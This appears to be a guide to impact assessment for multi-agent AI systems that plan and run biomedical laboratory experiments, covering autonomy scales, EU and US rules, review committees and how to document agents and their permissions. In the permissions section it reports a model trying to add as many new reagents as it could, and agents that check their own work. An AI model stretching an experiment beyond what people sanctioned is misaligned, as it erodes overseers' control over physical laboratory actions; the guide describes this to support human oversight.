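# Impact assessment for autonomous multi-agent AI systems in scientific and biomedical research

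## Multi-agent research systems and impact assessment: the basics

A multi-agent research system is a group of AI programs that divide the work of a scientific investigation. One program plans while others read papers, write code, check the work or operate laboratory instruments, and they exchange results as messages. Researchers build such systems for drug discovery, genomics, chemistry and materials science. A person approves every step in some systems, but only sets the goal and collects the results in others.

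An impact assessment is a documented judgement of how a system like this is likely to affect people, society and the environment. Its purpose is to decide whether to use the system, and under what conditions.

### What an agent is

Ahn (2026), in *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*, reserves the word "agent" for a system that pursues a goal by repeatedly choosing an action, observing the result and revising its plan. By this definition, a chatbot that answers one prompt and stops is not an agent, even if its answers are long and fluent or a calculator or database improves them.

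Most current agents run on a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to produce more text. The model acts by writing a structured request, such as "search this database for this gene". Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, carries out the request, since the model cannot open a file or move a robot arm itself. The harness adds the result to the text that the model processes next, and the model then writes another request. The harness also keeps the logs and sets the permissions, which determine which tools the model can call and which calls must wait for a person. The harness is the part of an agent that an assessor can inspect, because nobody can yet confidently infer a model's intentions from its internals.

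### How several agents work as a team

A single agent often lacks some of the skills an investigation needs. In *Empowering Biomedical Discovery with AI Agents*, Gao, Fang and colleagues (2024) therefore propose splitting the work into subtasks, each handled by an agent with its own tools and specialist knowledge. Agents can pool ideas, consult one another, argue opposite sides of a question, or revise a shared answer over several rounds. A human expert can also fill one of the roles.

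A multi-agent research system usually has a planner that divides the request into tasks, specialists that carry them out, and a critic that checks the results. *A Review of Multi-Agent AI Systems for Biological and Clinical Data Analysis* (Spieser, Balapour and colleagues, 2026) describes two further parts, a shared memory where agents can leave findings for one another and an orchestration layer, the software that routes messages and assigns tasks. One of the review's examples, GPCR-Nexus, answers questions about a large family of drug targets. A planner splits the question, search agents query the literature and a structured database in parallel, a reviewer filters what they find, and a synthesizer writes the answer with its evidence.

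Designers disagree about how tightly to script the agents' work. In LangGraph, an open framework, the developer specifies in advance which steps can follow which, so an auditor can replay a run and a laboratory can require human approval at a chosen point. CrewAI, another framework, gives the agents roles and lets them work out the sequence as they go. Spieser and colleagues favour scripted frameworks for safety-critical work, which seems right, at least where the agents control equipment.

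The same review estimates that multi-agent systems use 15 to 50 times as many tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) as a standalone model. The agents may also be less distinct than they appear, because developers often build every role from the same language model with different instructions.

In a hypothetical example, a scientist asks whether any drug already on the market reduces scarring in human lung cells. The planner divides the question into subtasks. Literature agents search for the biological processes that drive scarring and for drugs that act on them, and record their findings in the shared memory. A hypothesis agent proposes thirty candidates with a reason for each. The critic removes those whose cited papers don't support the reason given, along with a few that would kill the cells at any useful dose. A coding agent specifies which well of a plastic plate gets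 which drug and at what dose, with untreated wells for comparison. An instrument agent translates this layout into commands for a pipetting robot. The robot fills the plate, a plate reader measures a marker of scarring, and an analysis agent compares the treated wells with the untreated ones. The planner drops the drugs that failed, narrows the doses for the rest, and starts a second round.

King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, calls every arrow in such a loop "a potential failure point", and the failures he describes closely match the lung example. A sound layout may be translated into the wrong robot commands, the robot may physically fail to carry out a correct command, or correct statistics may answer the wrong question. An exam for language models would not detect these kinds of mistakes.

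### From Adam and Eve to present systems

Machines ran this cycle before language models existed. Adam, a robot scientist its builders described in 2004 and 2009, investigated the functions of genes in yeast. It represented competing hypotheses in formal logic, selected experiments to distinguish between them, ran the experiments with laboratory robotics, and updated the probability of each hypothesis from the results. Eve, from 2015, applied the same approach to early drug discovery, with less emphasis on explicit hypotheses and more on searching efficiently through compounds. King, who helped build both, credits Adam as the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge through such cycles, and traces the self-driving laboratory to Eve. He is describing his own work and says little about rival claims, so Adam may not have been the first. Language models later made the approach far more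 general. Coscientist, a 2023 system built on GPT-4, planned chemistry experiments and ran them on robotic equipment, and recent multi-agent systems such as Co-Scientist, Robin and the Virtual Lab work on biomedical problems.

King sorts the current field into four overlapping classes. An AI scientific assistant helps with a task such as literature search or data analysis under close human direction. An agentic scientific system plans and executes a multi-step workflow on a computer. In the lung example, this means everything up to the plate layout. A self-driving laboratory chooses, runs and analyses physical experiments in a repeating cycle within a defined domain. It can work without an explicit hypothesis if it only has to find the conditions that give the highest yield. An AI Scientist covers the whole process, from scientific knowledge and hypotheses through experiments to revised theories,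 with a stated degree of autonomy.

These class names are not applied consistently. King classes Robin and Co-Scientist as agentic systems because neither has a fully automated physical loop. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) places both of them, and the Virtual Lab, at its level of "full agentic discovery", where a system conducts the entire cycle with minimal human intervention. Yet Ahn describes the Virtual Lab as human-guided. The more modest classification fits the facts better. An assessor does better to record what the system can do and who approves it, because a class name copied from a developer's paper may be an overstatement.

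### A scale of autonomy

King's own scale is useful for that purpose, because it counts human intervention and makes no claim about intelligence or merit.

| Level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Performs calculations or searches on explicit request | Form the question, hypotheses, experiments and conclusions |
| 1 | Carries out one bounded task, such as retrieving literature | Define the task, supply the inputs, interpret the result |
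| 2 | Links several tasks and may propose experiments | Select, pass on information and approve, again and again |
| 3 | Selects and runs experiments, analyses them and updates its model within a preset question | Set the objective, the available actions and the boundaries |
| 4 | Forms subsidiary questions and runs a research programme in a broad domain | Set high-level goals, resources, ethical limits and review points |
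| 5 | Identifies important problems and invents concepts and methods | Take no part in the discovery process |

For anyone responsible for a laboratory, the step from level 2 to level 3 matters most. At level 2, the system gives advice and a person carries it out, or at least approves it before a machine does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this arrangement "human in the loop", meaning that people keep the authority to decide by reviewing actions before they happen. At level 3, the person approves a whole space of experiments in advance, and the system picks within it. In the lung example, the scientist would approve the list of drugs, the dose range and the robot's permitted movements on Monday and see no individual plate until Friday. Ahn reports a real example in which the model GPT-5 designed plates for making proteins outside living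 cells, a cloud laboratory (a robotic facility that customers operate remotely) ran them, and the measurements informed the next round of designs.

An autonomy level is not a risk rating, though. A level 3 system that can only vary salt concentrations on a fixed plate may be safer than a level 2 system that has a credit card, an open internet connection and a tired supervisor who approves everything. Largely for this reason, King wants autonomy to be treated separately from reliability, scale and risk.

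Other scales can mislead an assessor. Gao and colleagues grade agents from 0 to 3 on hypotheses, experiments and reasoning, and use the lowest of the three as the overall grade. This is a fair way to judge scientific maturity but a misleading way to judge safety, because an agent with great freedom to run experiments and poor reasoning about them gets a low grade, which suggests low risk.

### What an impact assessment is, and what it isn't

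An impact assessment starts with the people a system affects. For the lung team, these include patients who might get a treatment sooner, cell donors, technicians who work beside the robot, other laboratories that will build on the result, and anyone who could be hurt by a misused version of the same system. The international guidance standard ISO/IEC 42005 (ISO, 2025) extends the assessment to a system's foreseeable applications and recommends updating it from design through use.

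A risk assessment covers only harms. It aims to understand how severe and how likely a potential harm is, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from a meeting of more than 100 participants. A laboratory could do this flawlessly for the lung team and still not know whether to go ahead, because a list of harms leaves out what patients lose if the laboratory does nothing. By contrast, CMS's *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, a law firm's commentary on the ISO guidance, describes a process for documenting benefits as well as harms. The terms are used loosely, however. The Singapore agenda places "downstream impact assessment" under risk assessment, so a document's title is little guide to whether it covers benefits.

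An ethics committee reviews one study at a time. It reads the protocol and asks, for instance, whether the cell donors gave consent. The lung team's agents revise their protocol after every round, and the same agents can move on to another disease next month. The committee's approval covers the study it reviewed but not the system that generates new studies.

A model evaluation measures what one model can do, or tends to do, under test conditions, such as how well it answers virology questions or how often it refuses dangerous requests. It concerns the model wherever anyone uses it, whereas an impact assessment concerns one system in one place. An assessor still needs the evaluation results. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons, and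 a laboratory should know that about a model before connecting it to a robot.

An impact assessment is most similar to a safety case, which Bengio and colleagues define as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given operational context. The developer typically writes the safety case and aims to establish that conclusion. An impact assessment has no conclusion to defend, so assessors can recommend against even a perfectly safe system if it would help nobody and tie up a scarce instrument for a year.

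### Why the team needs its own assessment

If the company behind the language model has tested it thoroughly and published everything, the university that runs the lung team might reasonably feel that the work is done.

An agent's tools change its results. Ahn describes an experiment in which Goodell and colleagues gave agents calculators built for clinical calculations. Incorrect responses fell from 88% to 16% for agents based on LLaMA models and from 64% to 4.8% for agents based on GPT models. A test without the calculators would have measured a different system from the one a hospital would use. Tools can also increase risk, because a tool that supplies missing expertise can supply it for a harmful task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* asks evaluators to document the system version, environment and task, since outcomes may depend heavily on the system's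 configuration.

An agent's permissions also matter. Ahn distinguishes an agent that proposes the next experimental condition from one that may buy reagents, operate equipment or release results without review. Both could run on the same model with the same test scores, as could an agent that only writes reports. An error in a report leaves a false sentence on a page, but King points out that an error in a laboratory command can damage equipment, waste scarce material or create a safety hazard.

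Other faults belong to no single agent. Ahn lists hidden intermediate messages, inconsistent shared records, confusion over authority, and responsibility so diffuse that nobody holds it. In the lung team, the analysis agent might read the plate map from round one after the instrument agent has moved on to round two. Each agent would do its own job correctly, but the drugs would be matched to the wrong wells and the third round would build on the error. Testing the two agents separately would not reveal the problem.

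Ahn doesn't say how often these failures occur, so the case for a separate assessment rests more on the structure of these systems than on a measured failure rate. That is enough to justify assessing them, but not to justify the same heavy procedure for every agent that searches a database. Ahn's rule is that the evidence required should grow with what the agent can do. The companion report to the Singapore agenda likewise ties release criteria to autonomy, the sensitivity of the domain and the scope of the system's capabilities.

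The companion report also acknowledges that current frameworks are only beginning to deal with multi-agent deployments, and it cites commercial secrecy as an obstacle to testing different companies' agents together. A laboratory that buys its literature agent from one vendor and its instrument agent from another may well find that neither vendor has tested the two together.

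## Deciding when to assess, who does it and which rules apply

If neither vendor has tested the lung team's agents together, the university that runs them has to assess the combination. It should start the assessment when it applies for funding.

### When to assess

Almost everything is still easy to change at the funding stage. The team hasn't signed with a cloud laboratory, nobody has drafted the donors' consent forms, and the agents' framework is only an item in the budget. Suppose the assessor first sees the system in launch week and finds that the harness cannot hold a reagent order until a person approves it. By then the university has paid for the harness and promised its funder results by the summer. The assessor can still object in a report, but the university will probably keep the harness.

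A launch assessment also goes out of date quickly. For example, the vendor might replace the language model in March, a postdoc might connect a purchasing tool in May, and by July the scientist might have stopped approving individual plates because the first two hundred were fine. None of these changes is a launch, so an institution needs a list of events after which it will review the assessment.

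| Event | What it puts in doubt | What to settle before going on |
|---|---|---|
| Funding application | Whether the project needs agents at all | Which permissions the agents will never need |
| First laboratory access | The assumption that errors stay on a screen | Physical limits, approval points, who can stop the robot |
| New model | Every test result from the old model | Which of those tests the earlier judgement relied on, and their results now |
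| New tool | The list of things the agents can do | What the tool makes possible in combination with the others |
| More autonomy | The assumption that a person sees each step | How far a mistake can travel before anyone looks |

*AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026), which broadly favours such systems, calls for audit trails, human checkpoints and explicit limits on agents' authority wherever they can trigger physical experiments. It treats loosely worded instructions as an inadequate safety layer.

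An increase in autonomy is the easiest event to miss, because a laboratory can hand over approval without any technical change. It is still a large step. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026), a roadmap sponsored by the US Department of Energy, reports evidence that most agents in production run only a handful of steps before a person intervenes. A laboratory that drops this check therefore has little experience from elsewhere to draw on.

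The research question can change as well. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) requires scientists with federal money to tell their funder when a project's aims change, and to keep checking whether the work has become dangerous. They can report a change only if somebody notices it. The lung team's planner revises its aims after every plate, so the laboratory has to decide in advance which revisions to send to a person.

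Not every software update requires a new assessment document. Often the assessor can reread the old one, mark the answers that are no longer true, and write a page on what has changed.

### Choosing a template

The most general candidate is ISO/IEC 42005, *AI system impact assessment* (2025), a 39-page standard that covers both how to carry out an assessment and how to document it. The clauses on procedure deal with timing, responsibilities, approval, and thresholds for sensitive or restricted uses. The clauses on documentation cover intended and unintended uses, data, models, the people affected, benefits and harms, failures, and foreseeable misuse. One annex covers how to fit the assessment alongside the others that a biomedical project will certainly have, and another contains a sample template.

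It has no heading for several agents working together. The lung team's plate-map error, in which one agent was still using the map from round one, would have to go under system failures. A writer working through the headings one by one could easily miss it.

A group at Stanford published a narrower paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2024. Researchers going through the university's AI ethics review had asked how to keep others from misusing their technology. David Magnus, one of the paper's leaders, said they "had no idea of what to do". According to Stanford HAI's *Managing Risks in AI-Powered Biomedical Research* (2025), the group worked through three example areas: drug and chemical discovery, synthetic datasets, and passive monitoring of patients. The group recommends restricted access, audits of the underlying data for bias, more transparent models, continuing contact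 with outsiders, and a protocol for stopping a project whose risks outweigh its benefits. Because the paper is about misuse, it is little help with unintentional errors that pass from one agent to the next, or with the safety of technicians who work beside robots.

Microsoft's Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template, published in 2022, is a form for product teams. For each intended use, the team lists the stakeholders, the benefits and harms, and the consequences of failure or misuse. The template is free, and a small laboratory could fill it in within a week. But it doesn't cover pathogens or laboratory equipment, and it suits a product with one purpose much better than a group of agents that choose their next experiment.

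Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a scored questionnaire for federal departments that automate administrative decisions, such as who receives a benefit. The score places the system at one of four impact levels, with stricter requirements at higher levels. The lung team makes no decisions about members of the public, so it would probably score low even if its chemistry were very dangerous. In this field, the questionnaire makes sense almost only for a ministry that wants agents to rank grant applications or select patients for a public programme.

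For most laboratories, ISO/IEC 42005 is the best framework, with the Stanford recommendations added where the agents design drugs or chemicals. In both cases, the assessor will have to add a page for each agent, listing its tools, its permissions, whose messages it acts on, and who can change its instructions. *Ethical Risks of Medical AI Agents and a Governance Framework* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 58 sources, provides some support for these additions. It found indications that tool use, persistent memory and coordination between agents may amplify errors and blur responsibility. However, only 12 of the sources concerned agents in the strict sense, and the review presents its own framework as a proposal that has not yet been validated.

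### What European law requires

The EU's general law on AI, the AI Act, does not cover most of the lung team's work. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models, along with their output, if they were developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on an AI system before it reaches the market or enters service, but not testing in real-world conditions.

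Both exclusions can lapse without any change to the software. If the university licenses the lung team's hypothesis agent to a company for commercial work, or a hospital starts using it to pick treatments, research is no longer its sole purpose. A laboratory that buys a general office agent and uses it for biology has a weak case for exclusion from the start, because the product was not developed specifically for science. A system excluded from the AI Act may still be subject to other EU rules. Li and colleagues note that the EU also applies its data-protection law and medical-device rules to AI in healthcare.

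The Act's own impact assessment, set out in Article 27, covers fundamental rights. Once the Act's duties for high-risk systems begin to apply, public bodies and private providers of public services will have to complete one before they first use most of the high-risk systems on the Act's list. Anyone who uses AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance will also have to complete one. The assessment must describe how and how often the system will be used, who it is likely to affect, the specific risks of harm, the human oversight, and the response if something goes wrong. A public hospital whose agents triage emergency patients would be covered, but the lung team would not. European AI law therefore currently requires no impact assessment for the kind of system that plans and runs laboratory experiments.

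### US policy on dangerous biology

In the United States, the main rules apply according to the type of biological research and its funding, whether or not AI is involved. A May 2025 executive order called for an end to "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more harmful, for example by helping it spread or resist treatment. The policy carrying out the order followed on July 20, 2026. It replaces the 2024 policy on dual-use research and its predecessors, so university web pages that still use the 2024 categories are out of date.

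Under the U.S. government's new policy, the principal investigator (the project's lead scientist) determines whether a proposal is dangerous or potentially dangerous and attests to this in writing. If it may be potentially dangerous, the investigator and an institutional review entity of at least five experts write an initial risk-benefit analysis. If a federal agency is considering the proposal for funding, they add a full assessment and a plan for keeping the work out of the prohibited category. A single independent federal body then makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days, and the agency decides. If work already under way may meet the definition of dangerous research, the investigator must halt it immediately and notify the institution and the funder within 24 hours. An institution can lose its federal life-science funding for up to five years for violations.

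The policy mentions AI mainly as an exception. Purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, is not prohibited unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person "of concern". The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make the agent. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will also convene a group to monitor developments.

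This boundary works reasonably well when a person reads a design, thinks about it and writes a proposal to build it. In a closed loop, a design can become a plate of living cells the same afternoon, without a proposal. The investigator still has a duty to keep evaluating and to halt, but can meet it only if the harness stops when a design is about to become an order or a robot command. An assessor should check for that stop. The gap was visible before the policy came out. The US National Academies, which held a workshop on computational biology in April 2025, noted that dual-use policies typically focus on physical laboratory work and serve computational studies poorly. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues likewise write that existing policy does not address the dual-use concerns raised by capable models and remotely accessible laboratories.

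The new system was also unfinished in late 2026. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) page *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps all research that NIH had flagged as potentially dangerous on hold until the agency sets its own requirements. Agencies had 120 days, until November 17, to publish guidance. About a week later, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still had the policy on its watchlist and listed no NIH guidance. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their review entities. CITI Program, a provider of research-compliance training, points out that one part of the policy requires this of every institution with federal life-science funding, while another requires it only of those whose research has dangerous potential.

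According to Harvard Medical School, by July 13, 2027, NIH-funded laboratories must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that adhere to the national screening policy. The same requirement applies to benchtop synthesis machines by October 11. An agent with permission to order reagents needs this restriction built into its harness rather than written in its instructions.

Outside the United States, WHO's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022) covers biological risks and dual-use research. It is not binding, so it is most useful to laboratories in countries with few rules of their own. UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, takes a broader view of misuse risk than the US government does. Its *Statement on research with potential misuse risk* lists unrestricted access to predictive and computational technologies that may enable risky research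 as one example. A British team could therefore have to address misuse risk before starting any laboratory work.

### What the committees review, and what they miss

NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) names three pillars of institutional oversight in biomedical research. Ethics boards protect human participants, and most jurisdictions legally require them to review biomedical studies, according to *EthicAlly* (2025), a paper on software that helps researchers prepare for ethics review. Animal-care committees review experiments on live animals, including whether the scientists need to use animals and how they will limit the animals' pain. Biosafety committees review work with hazardous biological material.

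In the United States, the biosafety committee may soon oversee a wider range of research. The current NIH rules cover recombinant or synthetic DNA and RNA. NIH's *Draft Policy Table of Changes* (2026) would extend them to biohazards in general, including toxins, prions and unmodified pathogens that cause human disease. The comment period closed on October 19, and NIH has not yet adopted the draft.

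If the lung team buys anonymous donor cells, modifies no genes and uses no animals, quite possibly none of the three committees will ever see the project. Nobody reviews the purchasing tool, the planner's freedom to move to another disease, or the results the agents send to other laboratories. Even if a committee approved the first protocol, forty small changes, each too minor to report, can add up to an experiment it would have refused.

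A university could fill the gap by making one existing committee explicitly responsible for the agents, or by adding a separate review. Stanford's AI ethics review shows that a separate review is feasible. It would take less work to write a rule specifying which changes made by an agent count as amendments that must go back to the committee.

That fix gives committees more paperwork, and many people expect agents to overwhelm them with it anyway. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, argue that as the cost of producing a hypothesis approaches zero, the backlog moves to whatever stays scarce. *Research with AI Agents* (2026) describes funding programmes that already receive so many proposals that reviewers can hardly get through them without using AI themselves. Harvard Medical School reports that NIH now accepts only six applications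 a year from each investigator and does not treat applications that AI has substantially developed as the applicant's original ideas.

That evidence concerns funding and does not show that ethics or biosafety committees are receiving more protocols. These committees may be partly protected from an increase because Tomašev and colleagues expect laboratory work to be the bottleneck, and a laboratory with one robot has little reason to seek approval for a thousand experiments. The committees seem more likely to be burdened by frequent amendments to existing protocols than by many new protocols.

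AI could do some of the work. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) collects proposals to have language models find missing elements in a protocol, compare it with regulations and check it against past decisions, while people keep the hard ethical judgements. This makes sense for catching a missing consent form, but less so for judging novelty or risk, since *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* warns that AI evaluators of grants and papers may favour those that resemble past work. Committees could also approve a bounded set of experiments in advance, such as a list of drugs and a dose range, and require a fresh application for anything outside it. This would give them far fewer documents to read, though each would be harder to judge.

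### Who writes, who refuses, who signs

The principal investigator, or a colleague who knows the experiments equally well, should write the assessment, but much of the evidence has to come from others. The model's developer has the test results and knows when the version will change, the harness vendor can show the permissions and a sample of the logs, and the cloud laboratory knows what its robot physically cannot do. The biosafety officer and whoever manages the donors' data will know things the vendors don't. If a vendor declines to answer a question, the writer should record the refusal and leave the answer blank.

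The power to refuse should belong to someone outside the project who can enforce a refusal, for example by controlling the credentials that connect the agents to the robot. Otherwise the project can ignore the refusal. The US policy bars members of the institutional review entity from reviewing research in which they have a conflict of interest, but the independent federal body can only make recommendations, and the funding agency decides.

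A senior person who controls the laboratory's budget should sign the assessment by name and accept the residual risk for the institution. Someone should also be answerable for each agent's permissions. An agent may help draft the assessment, but it can't fill any of these roles because nobody can hold it to account.

Whether developers should assess their own systems is more contentious. In a university, the developer is often the principal investigator's own group. Developers know where the system is fragile, can see logs and instructions that outsiders can't, and can fix a fault the day they find it. An outside assessor who arrives with a questionnaire will mostly learn what the developer chooses to explain. The US policy starts with the investigator's own determination, and any scheme covering thousands of projects would probably have to do the same.

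But the developer also wants the project to go ahead. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine critical of federal oversight in this area, reports that the federal panel set up to vet risky pathogen experiments under the 2017 policy reviewed only a handful and allowed almost all of them. A panel that reviews only the projects others refer to it can miss most of those it was set up to vet. Commercial developers have a further reason to be optimistic. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues observe that several of the best-funded companies in autonomous discovery, one of which raised a $300 million seed round, have published little peer-reviewed validation of their claims. The developer of a literature agent also cannot know that a particular university has connected the agent to a robot, a freezer of donor cells and a purchasing account.

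The US policy addresses the conflict of interest partly through random audits. The federal review body may check up to a quarter of all "not dangerous" attestations each year, and a deliberately false one can end an institution's funding. A university could do this on a small scale by having someone outside the group re-examine a few of its "low impact" judgements every year. It makes sense for the developer to document the system, the laboratory to assess its use, and a person with no stake in the project to decide whether the system gets access to the robot. Where the laboratory built the agents itself, the same people do the first two jobs, so the decision-maker's independence matters even more.

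## Describing the system and its uses

The person who decides whether agents get access to a laboratory robot needs an exact written description of the system they would be connecting. The rest of the assessment depends on this description. If it leaves out a purchasing tool, for example, nobody will assess what happens when an agent buys the wrong thing.

### Describe the whole system

The description of a system needs to cover more than its language model, as a test at AutoDNA shows. AutoDNA is a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which agents design and run experiments on DNA. *Nature* published the finished work on November 4, 2026. An earlier preprint, *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), describes a test in which the system was asked to check samples for a genetic sequence. Without descriptions of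 the instruments, the agent that writes control code produced only an outline, with steps such as "mix" and "incubate" that no machine could follow. With them, it wrote code that moved the tubes, heated them to 39 degrees and measured their fluorescence. Anyone who saw only the outline would have concluded that the agent couldn't run an experiment.

Assessing the model alone can also exaggerate the danger. A model with an alarming score on a virology exam might be used in a particular laboratory only to keep the freezer inventory.

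A model and a system built around a model can also get different test scores. MGI Tech (2026), a laboratory automation vendor, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 43.5% on ProtocolQA, a test of reasoning about laboratory protocols, while its own multi-agent system, ProtoPilot, scored 52.38%. It gives the human expert score as 54%. These are the vendor's own figures, and the announcement doesn't name the model inside ProtoPilot, so the nine-point gap could come from the agents or from a different model. The arrangement of the agents is also worth recording. PNNL (2026), a US national laboratory, built a multi-agent system called AutoLabs for a single robot that mixes, heats, stirs and filters materials. Its researchers tested 20 arrangements of the agents, ten times each, according to R&D World.

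A system changes more often than its model, so each component should have its own line and version number in the description. After an update, the assessor can see which lines to reread.

The system's boundary should include everything that can change what the robot does next, regardless of who owns it. *Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories*, a review of the field, lists a 2021 project in which a company's control system remotely ran a screening robot in a government laboratory. Neither organization could have described that system adequately by looking only at its own part.

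### Agents, models and messages

Each agent's page should give its job, its standing instructions, the exact model and version, and its tools, permissions and incoming messages. The preprint on AutoDNA describes six agents, and readers can reconstruct much of this information from it.

| Agent | Job | Acts on messages from | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment Planner | Designs procedures and decides whether to run another round | The user and the other agents | The plan |
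| Literature Researcher | Finds procedures in published papers | Experiment Planner | What the planner reads |
| Hypothesis Proposer | Suggests why a result was poor | Experiment Planner | What the planner tries next |
| Reagent Manager | Tracks the stock of reagents | Experiment Planner | Which procedures the planner rejects |
| Program Developer | Writes and corrects control code | Experiment Planner, Hardware Executor and Validator | The commands to the instruments |
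| Hardware Executor and Validator | Schedules and runs the code, then checks the results | Program Developer | The instruments, and the results the planner receives |

The last two rows should worry an assessor a little, because the Program Developer checks its own code and the agent that runs the experiment also validates the result. Self-checking worked at least once, when the Program Developer noticed that it had left out a reagent transfer. Without that transfer, the instruments would have heated and measured empty wells. Wu and colleagues don't report how many such mistakes it missed. *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世* (江, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the *Nature* version, describes an execution and scheduling system that checks programs and tracks the state of each instrument. The assessor should find out whether those checks use fixed rules or another language model, because fixed rules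 are less likely to repeat a language model's mistakes.

The preprint doesn't name the underlying language model or specify whether all six agents share one. The description should list the model as "unknown" and name whoever has been asked about it. A plausible guess would be worse than a blank because it could lead the assessor to look up safety tests for the wrong model.

Message routes are easiest to check by drawing them as arrows and following them backwards from the robot. In AutoDNA, the arrows lead back from the instruments through the Hardware Executor and Validator, the Program Developer and the Experiment Planner to two sources outside the team of agents: the user's request and the published literature. A badly written paper could therefore affect what the robot does. An organization chart of the agents would not show this because it would leave out the literature.

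### Data and memory

The data field covers what the agents read, what they keep and what they send elsewhere. AutoDNA's agents read papers, instrument manuals, stock records and measurements, and they also have a knowledge base. After the agents worked out a procedure for making DNA, the team saved it there, and the agents later retrieved and ran it directly. This saves days of work, but a mistake in a stored procedure would affect every experiment that used it. The description should therefore state who can edit the knowledge base and how to remove an entry.

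Freedom Bunker's *China's New 'AutoDNA' AI Lab Needs Humans For Just Two Chores* (2026) reports that AutoDNA identified and validated a clinically detected cancer mutation, KRAS G13D. A hospital that wanted to repeat this with its own samples would need to know whether any patient's sequence leaves the building. That depends partly on whether the language model runs on the laboratory's computers or a company's, which is unknown because the model field is blank. The article also reports that the code is on GitHub and the agents' outputs are in a public archive, so an assessor could probably fill some of these gaps in an afternoon.

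### Permissions

A permission list records everything each agent is technically able and allowed to do. The assessor compares this list with the authorized scope, meaning what the people in charge have approved, and asks the laboratory to remove any permissions outside that scope.

Each entry in an agent's list of permissions needs an action, an object and a limit. "Uses the pipetting robot" is too vague for software to enforce, but "dispenses these twelve reagents, up to 50 microlitres per well" is specific enough. Reading from an instrument and operating it should be separate entries, because an agent that only checks whether the centrifuge is free doesn't need to be able to start it. *Artificial intelligence and automation in enzyme engineering* describes a laboratory whose agents can do both.

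A permission list should set specific limits on reagents. In the GPT-5 protein experiments, which OpenAI ran with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, the model tried to include as many new reagents as it could, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. This was harmless in a protein mixture, but a permission list that said only "may use reagents" would have allowed it.

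AutoDNA's agents had similar freedom when the team asked them to improve the yield of DNA synthesis. They switched to a different washing buffer, added a detergent, and raised the concentrations of a cobalt salt, the enzyme and the DNA building blocks. Over these rounds, the yield per added letter rose from 93% to 98%. They then shortened the reaction and stopped when the yield fell. Wu and colleagues present it as an advantage that no person had to define the range of options beforehand. It also means that nobody can list the experiments in advance. An assessor can still list the reagents within the robot's reach, which limit the experiments more firmly than any plan does. The preprint doesn't specify whether an agent can order new reagents.

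The instruments a system uses can also change during a run. When three users submitted experiments at once, one experiment needed a heater that another was using, so the Program Developer rewrote that experiment's code to use a thermal cycler, a machine that heats and cools samples. A permission list that included only the heater would have been wrong within hours. The list should cover every instrument that can do the same job and mark any that the agents must never use as a substitute, such as a machine reserved for patient samples.

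### Physical equipment

Robotic arms and pipettes connect AutoDNA's instruments, which include centrifuges, heaters, thermal cyclers and a DNA sequencer. 中村 (2026) reports more than 20 types of instrument in *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか*. In the longest demonstration, the system encoded digital data as DNA sequences, synthesized and stored the DNA, read it back, and recovered the original data exactly. This took 11,382 hardware operations, according to 江.

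The preprint reports an earlier run of the same kind, with 25 instruments and 9,365 steps in 162.9 hours, or nearly seven days. The two runs used different versions of the system, so a description can use both sets of figures but should not combine them. It should also define its units. In the preprint, each call to one instrument function counts as a step, so closing a lid counts as much as a long heating cycle. Counts also differ between reports of the Ginkgo project. Scientific American gives more than 36,000 tests in two months, while Yellowstone Public Radio's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026) gives more than 30,000 experiments in six months.

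The description should also cover what the equipment can't do. The earlier storage run wrote a 46-byte quotation into 78 strands of DNA, each only eight letters long. The measured yield was 97.7% per added letter, so the share of strands that reach full length is 0.977 to the power of the number of letters. That gives 83% for eight letters, about 10% for a hundred, and practically nothing for a thousand, roughly the length of a small gene. Instructions to the agents can't change this limit, but the laboratory could remove it by buying a better synthesizer or letting users bring their own DNA.

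Each instrument's entry should also record how anyone would notice a failure, since a pipette that draws up air instead of liquid, for example, may well report success. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026), a preprint, lists silent failures, gradual drift, contamination and sample mix-ups among the persistent problems of biological experiments.

### People, approvals and ways to stop

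People make scientific decisions for AutoDNA, although news reports tend to describe it as needing them only to restock supplies and maintain the equipment. 中村 mentions these two chores and adds that the system ran particular experiments in a facility that people had prepared for it. In the preprint, the user chose the type of test, decided that any sample with a fluorescence above 3,000 should count as positive, and ranked yield above speed. Ginkgo's founders likewise told Yellowstone Public Radio that humans still have to supply the right questions and constraints. This puts AutoDNA at roughly level 3 on King's autonomy scale, where people set the question and the system chooses the experiments. The description should list people by the decisions they make and include the hours when they are in the building.

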